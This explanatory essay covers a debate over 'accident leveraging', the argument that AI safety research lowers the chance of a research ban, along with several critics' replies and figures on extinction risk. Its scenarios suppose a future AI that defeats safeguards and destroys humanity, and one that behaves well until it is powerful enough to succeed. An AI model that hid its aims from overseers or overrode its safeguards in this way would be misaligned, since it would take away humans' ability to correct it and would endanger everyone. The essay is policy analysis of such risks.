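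Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that much safety research has a hidden drawback, because it reduces the chance of a ban on further AI research. In one of their scenarios, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 developers have built a more powerful AI that defeats the old safeguards and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the shock might have led to a ban in time. They propose "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident into a ban on dangerous research. They also want advocates to hold the whole industry responsible rather than a few bad companies.

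They accept that the hidden harm of preventing an accident is hard to estimate, and even a rough estimate varies widely with the assumptions. Suppose an accident would create a 5% chance of a lasting ban, and the ban would reduce the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. Preventing the accident would then raise that risk by half a percentage point, equivalent to 40 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If the chance of a ban were 0.1% and the reduction one point, the figure would be 80,000. If the accident were just as likely to speed up a race and raise the risk of extinction by the same amount, there would be no hidden harm. Nobody has good evidence for choosing among these assumptions.

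In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Peder Skjelbred and Aksel Sterri doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the risk of serious accidents for the sake of an uncertain future ban. They also doubt that this would lead to a ban, partly because companies could explain away a small accident. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, so there might be no warning. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility if they then used it to demand a ban.

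Skjelbred and Sterri suggest building a movement around job losses instead, and even consider supporting faster automation so that workers react sooner. They admit that this has some of the same ethical problems. It would also speed up the use of AI in the hope of later stopping its development.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, imagines a regulator that enforces weak safety rules because it hopes an accident will win support for a ban. That regulator would use the victims as a mere means to help other people. A regulator that allowed weak rules only to promote economic growth might avoid that objection, but it would leave humanity's survival largely to luck. She adds that some dangers build up gradually across many connected systems, as they did in banking before the 2008 financial crisis, so early failures may do too little damage to alarm anyone.

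In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to work hard for a ban after an accident. They also doubt that anger over automation would lead to a lasting ban, since protests such as those of the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who opposed new machines, have mostly caused temporary delays. Unrest in one country would do little to change policy in another, and fast automation would make AI harder to give up.

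The reply answers the charge that they want people to be hurt, but it also weakens their case against safety research. If people should still try to prevent accidents, they should accept losing a possible warning. The original paper is less clear about this. It suggests that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer holding developers liable after an accident over licensing models before release, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents.

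Their point about borders also applies to bans that follow accidents. In the main version of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of a global catastrophe is 6.7% if the leader and the follower both pause for 24 months and keep to the agreement, and 29% if the leader pauses alone at the best possible time. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about danger, but they illustrate why an accident that stopped AI development in only one country might do little for humanity's safety.

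Even someone who wants a ban has strong reasons not to rely on disasters. People would certainly die, but a ban might not follow, and if it did, it might not be enforced or bring the expected benefits. Preparing a policy in advance and publicising near misses don't require any deaths. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves suggest that near-accidents might be enough to win support for a ban. Safety work can reveal these, as it did at OpenAI in September. If developers had to publish such incidents promptly, people who wanted a ban could use them as evidence without waiting for a disaster.
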